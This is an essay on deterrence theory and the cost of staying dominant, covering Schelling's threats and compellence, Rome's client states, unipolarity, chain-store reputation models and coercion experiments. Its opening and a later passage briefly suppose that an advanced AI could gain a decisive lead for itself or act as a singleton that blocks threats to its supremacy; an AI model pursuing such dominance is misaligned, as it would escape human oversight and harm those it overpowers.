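# Credible deterrence and the cost of staying dominant

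## What a threat is and what dominance costs

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it or to defeat it. Governments use it against invaders and courts use it against thieves, but much of the theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons that neither wanted to use. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed a large part of that theory. His book *Arms and Influence* (1966) treats military power mainly as a means of bargaining. His analysis implies that an actor much stronger than its rivals may seldom have to act on its threats if the rivals believe them, and so might hold its position while using little force. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up a similar idea because they think an AI system far more capable than people could give its controller, or gain for itself, a lead that rivals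 could not close.

However, dominance can be peaceful and still take considerable resources to maintain. To explain why, this section first describes how a threat works and then what a dominant power spends those resources on.

### Brute force and the power to hurt

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's book, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An army uses brute force to take or hold something regardless of what the opponent wants, as when stronger troops occupy a province or drive out an invader. The power to hurt gains nothing directly. Apart from revenge and sport, inflicting pain is useful only because people will change their behaviour to avoid it. The power to hurt is therefore "most successful when held in reserve", whereas brute force succeeds when it is used.

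Schelling uses prisons, which can serve either purpose, to show that the measure of success depends on which one is intended. Authorities who want to keep criminals off the streets succeed when they lock up many of them, while authorities who want to deter crime succeed when they have to lock up only a few. Counting prisoners would therefore understate the strength of the law in a country where the threat of jail works, and counting a dominant power's wars can mislead in the same way.

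Brute force, however strong, is also limited to what needs no cooperation from the victim. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to make him walk to the station, the policeman needs a painful hold that he eases as long as the man keeps walking. A dominant power may be able to keep others out of a territory by strength alone, but it has to give them a reason to pay taxes or open their laboratories to inspectors.

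People may not respect the power to hurt until they have seen it used. American troops used little brutality when they took Mexico City in 1847, and they traded the capital for everything they wanted from the war without having to say what they could do to it. Schelling thinks the Mexican government already understood, because American forces had earlier shelled Vera Cruz for two days and their commander had refused to let women and children leave.

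### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

A state can deter an attack by threatening to defeat it or by threatening to punish it. If the state can stop an army at the border, attacking is futile. American nuclear retaliation could have killed a hundred million people without stopping a Soviet attack already under way, so it could deter an attack only by threatening harm that far outweighed any gain.

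In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling coined the word compellence for using a threat to make someone do something, or undo something already done. Compellence differs from deterrence mainly in who has to act. A state that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, leaving the other side to decide whether to step on it. A state that wants to compel has to start something and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it can threaten only what it can itself bear until the pressure works. A state can threaten destruction far out of proportion to what it is protecting when its aim is to deter, because it never has to carry out a deterrent threat that works.

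Compellence also needs a deadline and a stopping point. A demand to "go back" has to specify how far, while "stop where you are" is already clear. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), illustrate the need for a deadline with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was ready to wait until hell froze over for a Soviet answer about the missiles. Slantchev considers this good drama but bad strategy, because the Soviets could have used the time to make the missiles operational. A dominant power should therefore usually find it easier to keep rivals from acquiring a weapon than to make them give one up.

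Both kinds of threat include an assurance, which is a promise that those who comply will not suffer the harm anyway. "One more step and I shoot" influences a man only if he also believes that he will live if he stops. Schelling insists that the assurance has to be as believable as the threat. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to strike first, which is what the threat was meant to prevent. In deterrence, evidence for the assurance builds up with each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots. The compeller's assurance ("move back a mile and I won't ask for a second") is much harder to prove in advance.

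### A threat as a game of two moves

A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener would carry it out if defied. Credibility is hard to achieve because punishing usually hurts the punisher too, and by the time punishment is due, the threat has already failed to prevent the defiance.

A rival moves first and either complies or defies. If it defies, the dominant power either punishes it or does nothing. Compliance is worth zero to both. If defiance goes unpunished, the rival gains 2 and the dominant power loses 4. Punishment takes 5 from the rival and wins back 3 of the dominant power's loss, by restoring ground or discouraging imitators, but carrying it out takes either 1 or 6 from the dominant power.

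| Outcome | Rival | Dominant power, when punishing costs 1 | Dominant power, when punishing costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival defies, no punishment | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Rival defies, punishment | −3 | −2 | −7 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Suppose punishing costs 1. If the rival defies it, the dominant power gets −2 by punishing and −4 by not punishing, so it would punish. The rival foresees this and complies, because complying gives it 0 and defying gives it −3. The prospect of punishment is the only reason the rival complies, even though no punishment takes place.

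Now suppose punishing costs 6. After defiance, the dominant power faces −7 if it punishes and −4 if it does not, so it would not punish. The rival foresees this too and defies it to gain 2. The punishment would still inflict a harm of 5 on the rival, but raising that to 500 would change nothing, because the dominant power would still have no reason to carry it out. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) trace the general test to the economist Reinhard Selten, who held that a commitment is credible if keeping it would be rational when it falls due. They add that real adversaries may believe a commitment that fails this test.

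The simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis that Slantchev gives his students fits the same pattern. Once the American blockade is in place, Soviet ships can run it or turn back. If they run it, the Americans would rather fight than suffer the humiliation of doing nothing. The Soviets know this, so they prefer to turn back.

The punishment need not hurt the rival more than it hurts the punisher, because each side compares only its own outcomes. Schelling observes that pedestrians who step into traffic make lorries stop, though a collision would be far worse for the pedestrian. He interprets the Western failure to intervene in Hungary in 1956 the same way. Western governments only had to think the Soviet Union was likely enough to fight that intervening was not worth the risk, whether or not they thought it was stronger or would suffer less in a war.

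A threat's credibility also depends heavily on what the punisher has at stake, though. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A government whose threat is doubted can try to change the payoffs or give up the option of backing down. Slantchev illustrates the second approach with a game in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. In the outcome he finds most realistic, each side escalates with a probability of one in five and loses 0.2 on average. A side that first destroys its own line of retreat, where its opponent can see, can expect to gain 1 instead, because the opponent must then choose between losing 1 by backing down and losing 5 by escalating. This is dangerous if the opponent doesn't notice or has already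 cut off its own retreat.

Real rivals are seldom certain either way, and the game extends easily to doubt. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that defiance brings punishment, and *q* its estimate of the chance of suffering the same harm despite complying. Let *h* be that harm and *g* the gain from defiance. Defying is then worth *g* − *ph* on average and complying is worth −*qh*, so the rival complies when

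(*p* − *q*)*h* > *g*.

With the harm at 5 and the gain at 2, as in the table, the gap between the two probabilities has to exceed 0.4. A rival that is sure it will be punished for defying, but sees a 70 per cent chance of attack even if it behaves, will defy because the gap is only 0.3. If the harm is 50, a gap of just over 0.04 is enough. A threat of severe harm can therefore deter a rival that strongly doubts it will be carried out, but not one that expects the same treatment whether it defies or behaves.

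### The four costs of dominance

Dominance comes in degrees. Writers on AI call an extreme form of it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals combined and to keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state such a lead, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

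The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and that it could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

An advantage on this scale need not work through threats. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale distinguishes capabilities that their holder can reveal from those that must stay secret. Nuclear weapons still work when everyone knows about them, so the threat alone may be enough. A secret swarm of drones loses its value once the other side learns of it, so its owner can benefit only by launching it. In Schelling's terms, the swarm is useful only for brute force, and its owner can't use credible threats to avoid a fight.

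Where a dominant power does rely on threats, its costs fall into four parts.

- **Forces.** The means of punishing have to exist before anyone defies. Schelling put American defence spending in the 1960s at 50 billion dollars a year, a bill that arrived whether or not anybody attacked.
- **Monitoring.** In the game the dominant power simply sees what the rival does. Outside it, rivals probe with what Schelling calls salami tactics, steps too small to provoke a response, each of which they can pass off as an accident. Somebody has to watch for these, and watching produces errors. As Slantchev points out, a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite. Missed violations lower *p* in the condition above, and false alarms that bring punishment raise *q*.
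- **Punishment.** Carrying out a threat, or enforcement, uses up lives and money and may bring retaliation.
- **Concessions.** A dominant power can also make compliance more attractive, through trade, aid or a share in decisions. Slantchev sees a strong case for improving the lot of dissatisfied powers until upsetting the existing order would no longer pay them. A concession worth *k*, which the rival forfeits if it defies, changes the condition to (*p* − *q*)*h* + *k* > *g*. Unlike a punishment, it falls due when the policy succeeds.

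Forces and monitoring together make up the standing cost, the amount a dominant power pays whether or not it ever punishes anyone.

The central claim about credible threats is that credibility reduces the cost of punishment, which is only one of these items. When the rival in the table complies, the dominant power spends nothing on enforcement. But the zero in that row leaves out the cost of the forces that made punishment possible, the monitoring that would have detected defiance, and anything the rival received for staying quiet. The argument that dominance can be cheap depends on whether credibility reduces this spending too, which is an open question. If everyone believes a power's threats, it might be able to shrink its army, but they might believe the threats because of the army.

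Self-enforcing dominance is dominance that rivals accept because each expects defiance to fail, so the holder almost never has to punish. The term also leaves this question open, as does the game. The game also keeps payoffs fixed, whereas in the real world power shifts, which can cause war even when everyone believes every threat.

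## A believed threat seldom has to be carried out

The argument that dominance can be cheap begins with a difference between threats and promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observes that a promise costs its maker something when it succeeds, and a threat when it fails. A government that promises aid to every neighbour that disarms has to pay each one that does. If it instead threatens to bomb any neighbour that arms, and they all believe it, it never has to bomb anyone. The saving grows with the number of neighbours, because the government would owe aid to each one that disarmed but spends nothing on carrying out threats that work.

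A threat can also be larger than necessary without any loss to the threatener, as long as the other person complies. Someone can threaten to blow up the room when a threat of mild discomfort would have been enough, whereas someone who promises too much has to hand over the excess. Schelling allows one exception. If the threatener has to display the weapon, and a grenade costs more than tear gas, threatening with a grenade wastes money. He thinks that for many threats this expense matters less than the risk of having to carry them out. For a state that keeps up its threats for decades, though, the expense of the weapons may well matter more.

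### Rome's client states

In *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976), the strategist Edward Luttwak distinguishes force from power. Force is what an army exerts when it fights or deploys, and it uses up men and supplies. Power is the obedience an army obtains because others perceive its strength. In *Modern Problems Require Ancient Solutions* (2020), the American army officer John Dzwonczyk explains that power is easier to sustain because it depends on what adversaries know, and they still have that knowledge after it has influenced them.

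Luttwak's main case is the early empire, from the accession of Augustus in 31 BC to the death of Nero in AD 68. Much of its border was a belt of client states, kingdoms and tribes that kept their own rulers but did what Rome wanted. They policed their own territory and handled minor raids at their own expense. Rome ordinarily stationed no troops in them, according to the website Classics of Strategy's summary of Luttwak's account. The legions were spread in a vast circle around Rome, but each client saw them as one overwhelming force that could attack it. The same army could therefore intimidate every client at once, and Rome could add another client without raising another legion. The historian Kimberly Kagan, in *Redefining Roman Grand Strategy* (2006), puts the whole army under Augustus at no more than 336,000 men, for an empire that ran from Spain to Syria and Egypt.

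To maintain the perception, Roman diplomats had to remind each client of Rome's full strength and keep the clients politically isolated from one another. Rome also paid subsidies and sometimes paid for a demonstration of force. At Masada, a fortress of little importance held by Jewish rebels, the Romans could have left a small force to starve the defenders out. Instead they mounted a full-scale siege with enormous earthworks, which Luttwak interprets as a message to anyone else considering revolt.

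From AD 69, emperors annexed most of the clients and posted the legions along the frontiers. Luttwak argues that Rome's effective power then became proportional to the number of its troops, because it was using them directly. Kagan estimates that the army had grown to between 400,000 and 450,000 men by the reign of Septimius Severus, which ended in 211.

Most ancient historians reject Luttwak's account. Kagan identifies six assumptions behind it, including that the legions served defensive purposes and that the whole empire followed one system at a time. She reports that later studies have shown all six to be wrong. Susan Mattern argues that emperors often fought for glory, and the conquests of Britain and Dacia look more like wars of expansion than measures of deterrence. Benjamin Isaac argues that the army in the East mainly held down the provinces where it was stationed. An early reviewer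 in The New York Review of Books doubted that Augustus had chosen a small army at all. Augustus never replaced the three legions he lost in Germany in AD 9, probably because he couldn't afford to, and by the end of his reign many soldiers had served thirty or forty years instead of the promised twenty. The reviewer also suspected that Agrippa I, a client king, owed his kingdom largely to his friendship with two emperors.

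In the preface to the 2016 edition, Luttwak replies that historians always have to infer a state's strategy from what it does. He says modern governments publish strategy documents and then go to war because of passing conceits.

Much of this dispute concerns whether the Romans planned their system, which matters little here. Clients may have obeyed out of fear even if Augustus kept his army small for lack of money. Isaac's objection is more serious, because soldiers who are holding down a province can't easily march against a client, and their pay is part of the cost of dominance. There is also some doubt about how fast legions could reach a client. Dzwonczyk stresses the Roman roads, which let legions redeploy faster than any other army of the time, while Kagan notes that units still could not move very quickly from one region to another. The reviewer thinks the system came close to disaster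 when revolts broke out between AD 6 and 9 and the German ambush followed. Because an army can't fight every client it deters at the same time, its limited capacity to punish matters as soon as several stop believing the threat.

### A lead too large to challenge

Each of Rome's clients was too weak to resist it alone. The political scientist William Wohlforth extended the argument to great powers in his 1999 article *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. The United States had then been the only superpower for eight years, and many of his colleagues expected other states to balance against it, that is, to offset its strength by building up arms or forming alliances, as European powers had done against Napoleon and Germany.

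Wohlforth answered that balancing is worthwhile only if it has some chance of success. Earlier leading states had been ahead in some respects and behind in others. Nineteenth-century Britain, for example, had the strongest navy and the most advanced economy but a smaller army than its continental rivals. The United States led in military, economic and technological strength at once. No other great power could sensibly adopt a policy that depended on beating it in a war or a long rivalry, so Wohlforth expected the contest for first place, a major cause of past wars, to disappear.

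Geography also helped. The United States lies across an ocean from the other great powers, which lie next to one another. If one of them armed itself heavily enough to challenge the Americans, it would frighten its neighbours first, giving them good reason to side with Washington. An alliance of several great powers would have a further problem, because each member would rather leave the effort to the others.

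This mechanism differs from Schelling's. In the condition from the previous section, (*p* − *q*)*h* > *g*, a threat works by raising the expected harm on the left side. An overwhelming lead also lowers *g*, the gain a rival can expect from defiance, because the attempt will probably fail even if nobody punishes it. When *g* is close to zero, a mild or doubtful threat is enough to deter the rival.

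Wohlforth's argument applies best to bids for leadership, which need great strength to succeed, and less well to smaller disputes. The United States fought Serbia in 1999, the year the article appeared, and later fought Afghanistan and Iraq. None of these governments could hope to overtake the United States, but each had something at stake that it was unwilling to give up. The argument also holds only while the American lead lasts, and China's economy has grown enormously since 1999.

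### How many rivals a threat stops

The easiest case is a single rival whose motives are known. Suppose it would gain 10 from defiance and lose 50 from punishment. If it expects no harm when it complies, the condition above reduces to 50*p* > 10, so it complies once it thinks punishment is more than 20 per cent likely.

Real rivals want different things. Schelling gives the example of burglars, some of whom steal for money and can be deterred by a moderate risk of prison, while others steal for fun and are harder to deter. Suppose that rivals' gains from defiance are spread evenly between 0 and 60 and that a punished rival still loses 50. A rival defies if its gain exceeds 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of punishment it sees. Even when punishment is certain, the one in six rivals with gains above 50 defy. When rivals see a 50 per cent chance of punishment, the 58 per cent with gains above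 25 defy.

If the rivals' estimate is accurate, the dominant power also has to punish that proportion of those who defy it. The table gives the results for several levels of belief.

| Chance of punishment | Rivals that defy | Rivals that suffer punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | 58% | 29% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 33% | 27% |
| 100% | 17% | 17% |

Strengthening a weak threat at first leads to more punishment, because many rivals still defy the dominant power and it punishes a larger share of them. The number of punishments peaks when the chance of punishment is 60 per cent, so a threat that rivals only half believe leads to the most punishment. A power that punishes every time punishes no more rivals than one that punishes a fifth of the time, but five rivals in six comply, compared with one in six. This is perhaps the best numerical argument for making threats fully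 credible, although it assumes that the power is able to punish everyone it has threatened and that rivals trust it to leave them alone if they comply.

Even when punishment is certain, the dominant power in this example has to raise the harm to 60 to eliminate defiance, so that nobody stands to gain more than they would lose. In theory, a harm of 120 with a 50 per cent chance of punishment would have the same effect, which is why governments are tempted to use heavy penalties instead of close inspection.

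A heavier or more certain threat has a drawback, which Schelling sets out in a small model. Any threat can fail for reasons unconnected with its size. The threatener may have misread what the rival wants, the message may not arrive, or the rival may already have committed itself. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of this. The dominant power gets 1 if the rival complies, 0 if it defies and goes unpunished, and −12 if the power has to punish it. If the power has committed itself to certain punishment, it can expect

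0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3,

which is worse than making no threat. But the first rival above needed only a 20 per cent risk to make it comply. If the power commits itself to punishing with a probability of one in four, it can expect

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 12 = 0.6.

Schelling therefore recommends the smallest threat that works. He notes that scaling down the punishment itself would have the same effect. This advice suits a power that knows its rivals' motives fairly well and fears an accident. When motives vary as widely as in the table, a smaller threat fails to deter some rivals that a larger one would have stopped, as Schelling acknowledges.

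### Cheap punishment and burned bridges

All these calculations start from what the rival believes, and the dominant power has to give the rival a reason to believe its threat. The simplest way is to make sure it would lose so little by punishing that it would obviously do so. In the two-move game of the previous section, the rival complied when the dominant power would lose 1 by punishing and defied when it would lose 6.

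A power can sometimes lower this cost by making a milder threat. Schelling gives the example of an army using tanks against rioters. The tanks' machine guns are so destructive that the crowd may not believe the crew will fire them. A bumper that gives a mild electric shock is far less frightening, but the crowd has no reason to doubt it, because it works automatically and nobody has to decide to kill anyone. A power can also invest in advance in things that make punishment easier, such as bases near a likely trouble spot, though this adds to its standing cost.

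Where a power would still lose a lot by punishing a challenger, it can remove its own option to back down. When the Greek commander Xenophon expected an attack, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so the enemy could see that they would have to fight. In the 1950s the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops from Taiwan to Quemoy, an island just off the mainland. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Both moves left the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a fight.

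Schelling argues that keeping open an option to back down is a liability if a rival can see it, and he thinks deterrence usually fails because someone believed he had seen such an option. He is also sceptical of governments that try to look impulsive. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told an American visitor in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin. Schelling thought that a country with a large defence budget should not have to rely on a leader's temper to make its threats credible.

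A government can also commit itself in public, so that backing down would damage its prestige. Another method, described in Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, is to create a risk that events will get out of control.

Binding oneself is dangerous when the other side has done the same, as Slantchev's escalation game showed. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) analyses a bargaining game in which both sides can try to commit themselves before knowing what the other has done. When an attempt requires little sacrifice, both sides try often enough that war sometimes breaks out, although neither wants it. The paper cites the Ohio Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to establish their claims. Local commanders clashed, neither government found a way to back down, and the two countries went to war.

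### Reputation and the chain store

The remaining source of credibility is a record of having punished before. When the young Roman emperor Commodus inherited a war on the Danube in AD 180 and wanted to go home, his advisers told him that leaving without a victory would embolden the enemy, according to an ancient account described in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review. By this reasoning, a war that isn't worth fighting for its own sake may still be worth fighting to deter others.

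A successful threat, however, does little to build a reputation for carrying out threats. The blog post *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* compares someone who has kept four promises with someone who has made four threats that all worked. The kept promises give people a reason to trust a fifth, but the successful threats don't show whether the person would carry one out, because they never had to. To build that reputation, the threatener must sometimes fail and then punish, or invest visibly in the means of punishing.

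In 1978, Selten found a deeper difficulty, the chain-store paradox. A chain has a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case both earn nothing.

If the chain reasons backward from the last town, it has no reason to fight any entrant. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten off, so the chain does better to share the market, and the competitor enters. In the nineteenth town a price war can't keep out the twentieth competitor, who will enter anyway, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every competitor therefore enters, and the chain earns 40 in total. Fighting the first few entrants seems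 the obvious way to frighten off the rest, and had the chain frightened off the first seventeen and shared with the last three, it would have earned 91. Selten accepted the logic, but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight the early entrants and expect it to work.

Two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, offered a solution in 1982. They supposed that competitors see a small chance that the chain is committed to always fighting, rather than an ordinary firm that dislikes price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it isn't committed.

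The rival with a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 50 shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose twenty such rivals decide in turn whether to defy a dominant power, and each initially sees a 1 per cent chance that the power is the committed kind. An ordinary power, in this example, dislikes punishing, but values one rival's compliance more than it dislikes punishing once.

The twentieth rival knows that an ordinary power would have no reason left to punish it, so it complies only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the power is committed. The nineteenth has more to fear, because an ordinary power might punish it as a bluff to impress the twentieth. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plans, an ordinary power under weak suspicion bluffs just often enough that a punishment would raise the twentieth rival's suspicion to 20 per cent. This makes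 the total chance of punishment five times the chance that the power is committed. The nineteenth rival therefore faces a more than 20 per cent chance of punishment, and complies, if it puts the chance of commitment above 4 per cent. By the same argument the eighteenth complies above 0.8 per cent, and the threshold falls by a factor of five with each earlier rival. A suspicion of 1 per cent is enough to make the first eighteen rivals comply without any punishment.

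In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result for a patient player who faces a long series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. In every equilibrium, the patient player earns, on average, nearly as much as if it could commit itself in advance, provided that its opponents see some chance that it is already committed. The same reasoning applies to the rivals above. A rival defies the power only if it thinks punishment is less than 20 per cent likely, whereas a committed power would certainly punish. If the power does punish, the next rivals revise their estimate of the chance that it is committed. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, that estimate rises at least fivefold. If it starts at 1 per cent, it passes 5 per cent after one punishment and 25 per cent after two, and from then on every rival complies.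 If it starts at one in a million, eight punishments are enough. Eight punishments at the beginning hardly matter to a power that cares about the distant future.

These results are the firmest theoretical support for the claim that staying dominant costs little, but they depend on conditions that governments can't count on. Rivals have to see what happened to earlier rivals and understand why. In these models, each rival also faces the dominant power only once. A state that expects to deal with that power for decades may defy it early and accept the punishment to earn a reputation for not giving in.

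### Whether governments judge by the past

The political scientist Daryl Press doubts that governments draw such inferences. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he examines how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, the disputes over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis. He concludes that they asked whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Press finds that Western leaders took him more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. If past behaviour had mattered most, they should have taken him less seriously each time.

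If Press is right, a dominant power can avoid wars that it would fight only to protect its reputation. But it can't save much on its forces, even if it has a long record of firmness, because rivals judge its threats by the forces it has now.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this view in *Revisiting Reputation*, a 2015 statistical study of international disputes. They found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes faced more challenges afterwards than states that had stood firm. They also identified a weakness in studies, like Press's, of crises. A government that takes an opponent's reputation seriously will often decide not to start a crisis with it. Governments that do start one have already taken the reputation into account, which would explain why their leaders spend the crisis discussing the military balance.

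This is a good reason to think that Press's cases understate the effect of reputation, because a dominant power benefits most from the challenges that never begin. The statistics also have a weakness. A state may back down because it is weak or divided in ways that its rivals can see but the data do not record, and those rivals might have challenged it regardless of its past conduct. Both findings can be true, with past conduct influencing whether a rival starts a dispute and present strength deciding how far it goes. A dominant power would then have reason to punish early defiance, as in the models, but would still need the forces to make the next threat believable.

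## Great power makes promises of restraint hard to believe

A dominant power can make its threats more believable by building up its forces or by punishing early defiance, but neither step gives a rival reason to expect peace if it obeys. In the condition (*p* − *q*)*h* > *g*, greater strength should raise *p*, the chance of punishment for defiance. But it may also raise *q*, the chance that a rival suffers the harm despite complying, and then fewer rivals could give in to a stronger power.

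Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a powerful state's promises of restraint are hard to believe because it can easily make further demands. It risks little by threatening a war it would probably win. Its target knows this and may see the present demand as the first of many. Even if the strong state sincerely intends to stop, it would gain later by breaking its word. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but one cannot show that it will keep the deal.

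### When obeying costs more than fighting

Suppose a strong state demands something that its target would lose 10 by giving up. If the target refuses, the strong state is certain to punish it, which costs the target 50. If the target complies, there is a probability *r* that the strong state will exploit it further, at a cost of 60. Complying therefore costs 10 + 60*r* on average, and the target complies only if

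10 + 60*r* < 50,

which means that *r* has to be below two thirds. A target that puts *r* at 0.7 expects to lose 52 by complying and 50 by defying, so it defies a threat that it fully believes. Making the threat more credible can't help, because the target is already sure of punishment.

When punishment is uncertain, the target compares 10 + 60*r* with 50*p* instead. The table uses invented probabilities for *r* and *p*, both rising with the challenger's strength, to show how a moderately strong state could obtain compliance where both a weaker and a stronger one fail.

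| Challenger | Chance of punishment | Chance of further exploitation | Cost of defying | Cost of complying | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 5% | 10 | 13 | Defies |
| Moderately strong | 80% | 30% | 40 | 28 | Complies |
| Overwhelming | 100% | 70% | 50 | 52 | Defies |

The overwhelming state could still gain compliance by threatening a heavier punishment. If the target would lose 80 by defying, it would comply even if it were certain of further exploitation, because the two losses from complying add up to only 70. The threat works as long as the punishment is worse than the initial concession and any later exploitation the target fears, combined.

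In Cebul and colleagues' theory, greater power could increase or reduce compliance overall, depending on whether it strengthens the threat more than it weakens the assurance.

### Goliath's curse

In *Goliath's Curse*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2010) uses reputation to explain why targets fear further demands. A target that gives in reveals that it would rather concede than fight, which encourages the challenger to demand more. The target therefore loses some of its reputation as well as what it concedes.

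In Sechser's model, a challenger that understands this can still avoid a war by asking for less or by offering something in return. In the example above, a target that puts *r* at 0.8 expects to lose 58 by complying, 8 more than by defying. The challenger could persuade it to comply by paying it slightly more than 8 or by reducing the demand from 10 to just under 2. A strong state could usually do either.

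It is hard to know how much to offer. If the challenger wrongly believes the target puts *r* at 0.7, it will think a payment of 3 is enough, and the target will refuse it. Sechser argues that military strength makes this mistake more likely, because strong challengers tend to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation.

Strength also makes a challenger more willing to gamble, as Sechser shows in a later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Suppose a challenger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war over territory worth 100. The war would cost a determined target 5 and a timid one 25, and the challenger thinks each type is equally likely. The determined target expects a net 15 from fighting (20 minus 5), so it will give up territory worth up to 85. The timid target would rather give up everything than fight.

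A challenger that would lose 20 by fighting does best to demand 85, which either target will accept. Demanding everything would get it 100 half the time and a war worth 60 the other half, for an average of 80. But if the challenger would lose only 4 by fighting, demanding everything is worth 88 on average, so it does that and accepts an even chance of war. Sechser also concludes that threats should succeed more often against targets known to be determined, because challengers demand less of them.

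His main historical case is the crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Joseph Stalin expected an eventual German attack and wanted to protect Leningrad, which lay close to the Finnish border. He demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. Soviet negotiators tried to find out how much the Finns would concede, at one point asking repeatedly whether they might give up one of the islands. Stalin moderated his demands at times, but he was confident that Finland would not dare to fight and rejected its counteroffers.

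The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. It won after more than three months and took more territory than it had demanded, but lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers. Both governments would probably have done better with a compromise. But Finland had good reason to fear what might follow a concession. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania admitted Soviet troops under threat that same autumn, and lost their independence the next year.

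Cebul and colleagues think that targets may resist for a simpler reason than reputation. A target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A side payment can compensate a target for looking weak, but a target that doubts the challenger's intentions needs evidence of restraint. Cebul and colleagues cite the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and later signed treaties to reassure his neighbours. They credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia, although Bismarck had been less restrained with France, from which Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine.

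### Testing threats and assurances separately

In historical cases, it is hard to separate the effect of power on threats from its effect on assurances. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tried to separate them with a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents acted as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it wants peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, which experts in the story take to mean provocations against American forces in the area.

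The researchers varied two details at random. Experts told some respondents that China had military superiority in the region and told others that the United States did. All respondents also read that China had agreed with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another group of islands. In one version China had kept to that agreement, and in the other it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States accepted. They also chose a response on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer.

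| Detail in the story | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, as the theory predicts. But the effect on the threat's credibility was about twice as large, and respondents were on balance less willing to resist a stronger China. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power makes assurances less believable, though it doesn't show that power makes coercion less effective overall.

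Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra strength could still make the threat much more believable. If a target already believes the threat, more power can add little to its credibility and may still damage the assurance. This prediction is reasonable, and it describes a dominant power better than the imaginary China does, but the experiment didn't test it.

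The participants were also ordinary citizens advising on islands that belonged to neither their country nor their families. A government that fears for its own survival might care much more about what happens after it gives in. The researchers expect real leaders to pay more attention to assurances than the public does, because leaders tend to think further ahead.

A record of restraint strengthened the assurance more than superiority weakened it, and it did not weaken the threat. The researchers found no sign that such a record helped a strong China less than a weak one. This suggests that a dominant power could offset the distrust its strength creates by keeping its agreements. To build that record, however, it has to forgo gains it could easily take, and the record may lose its value when a new leader takes over. Because good intentions are hard to prove in advance, Patell and Guest, among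 others, look for ways a state with advanced AI could demonstrate restraint.

### The record of demands

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), Sechser collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats made during wars. The target complied in full in 41 per cent of cases, and stronger challengers did worse than the rest.

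| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

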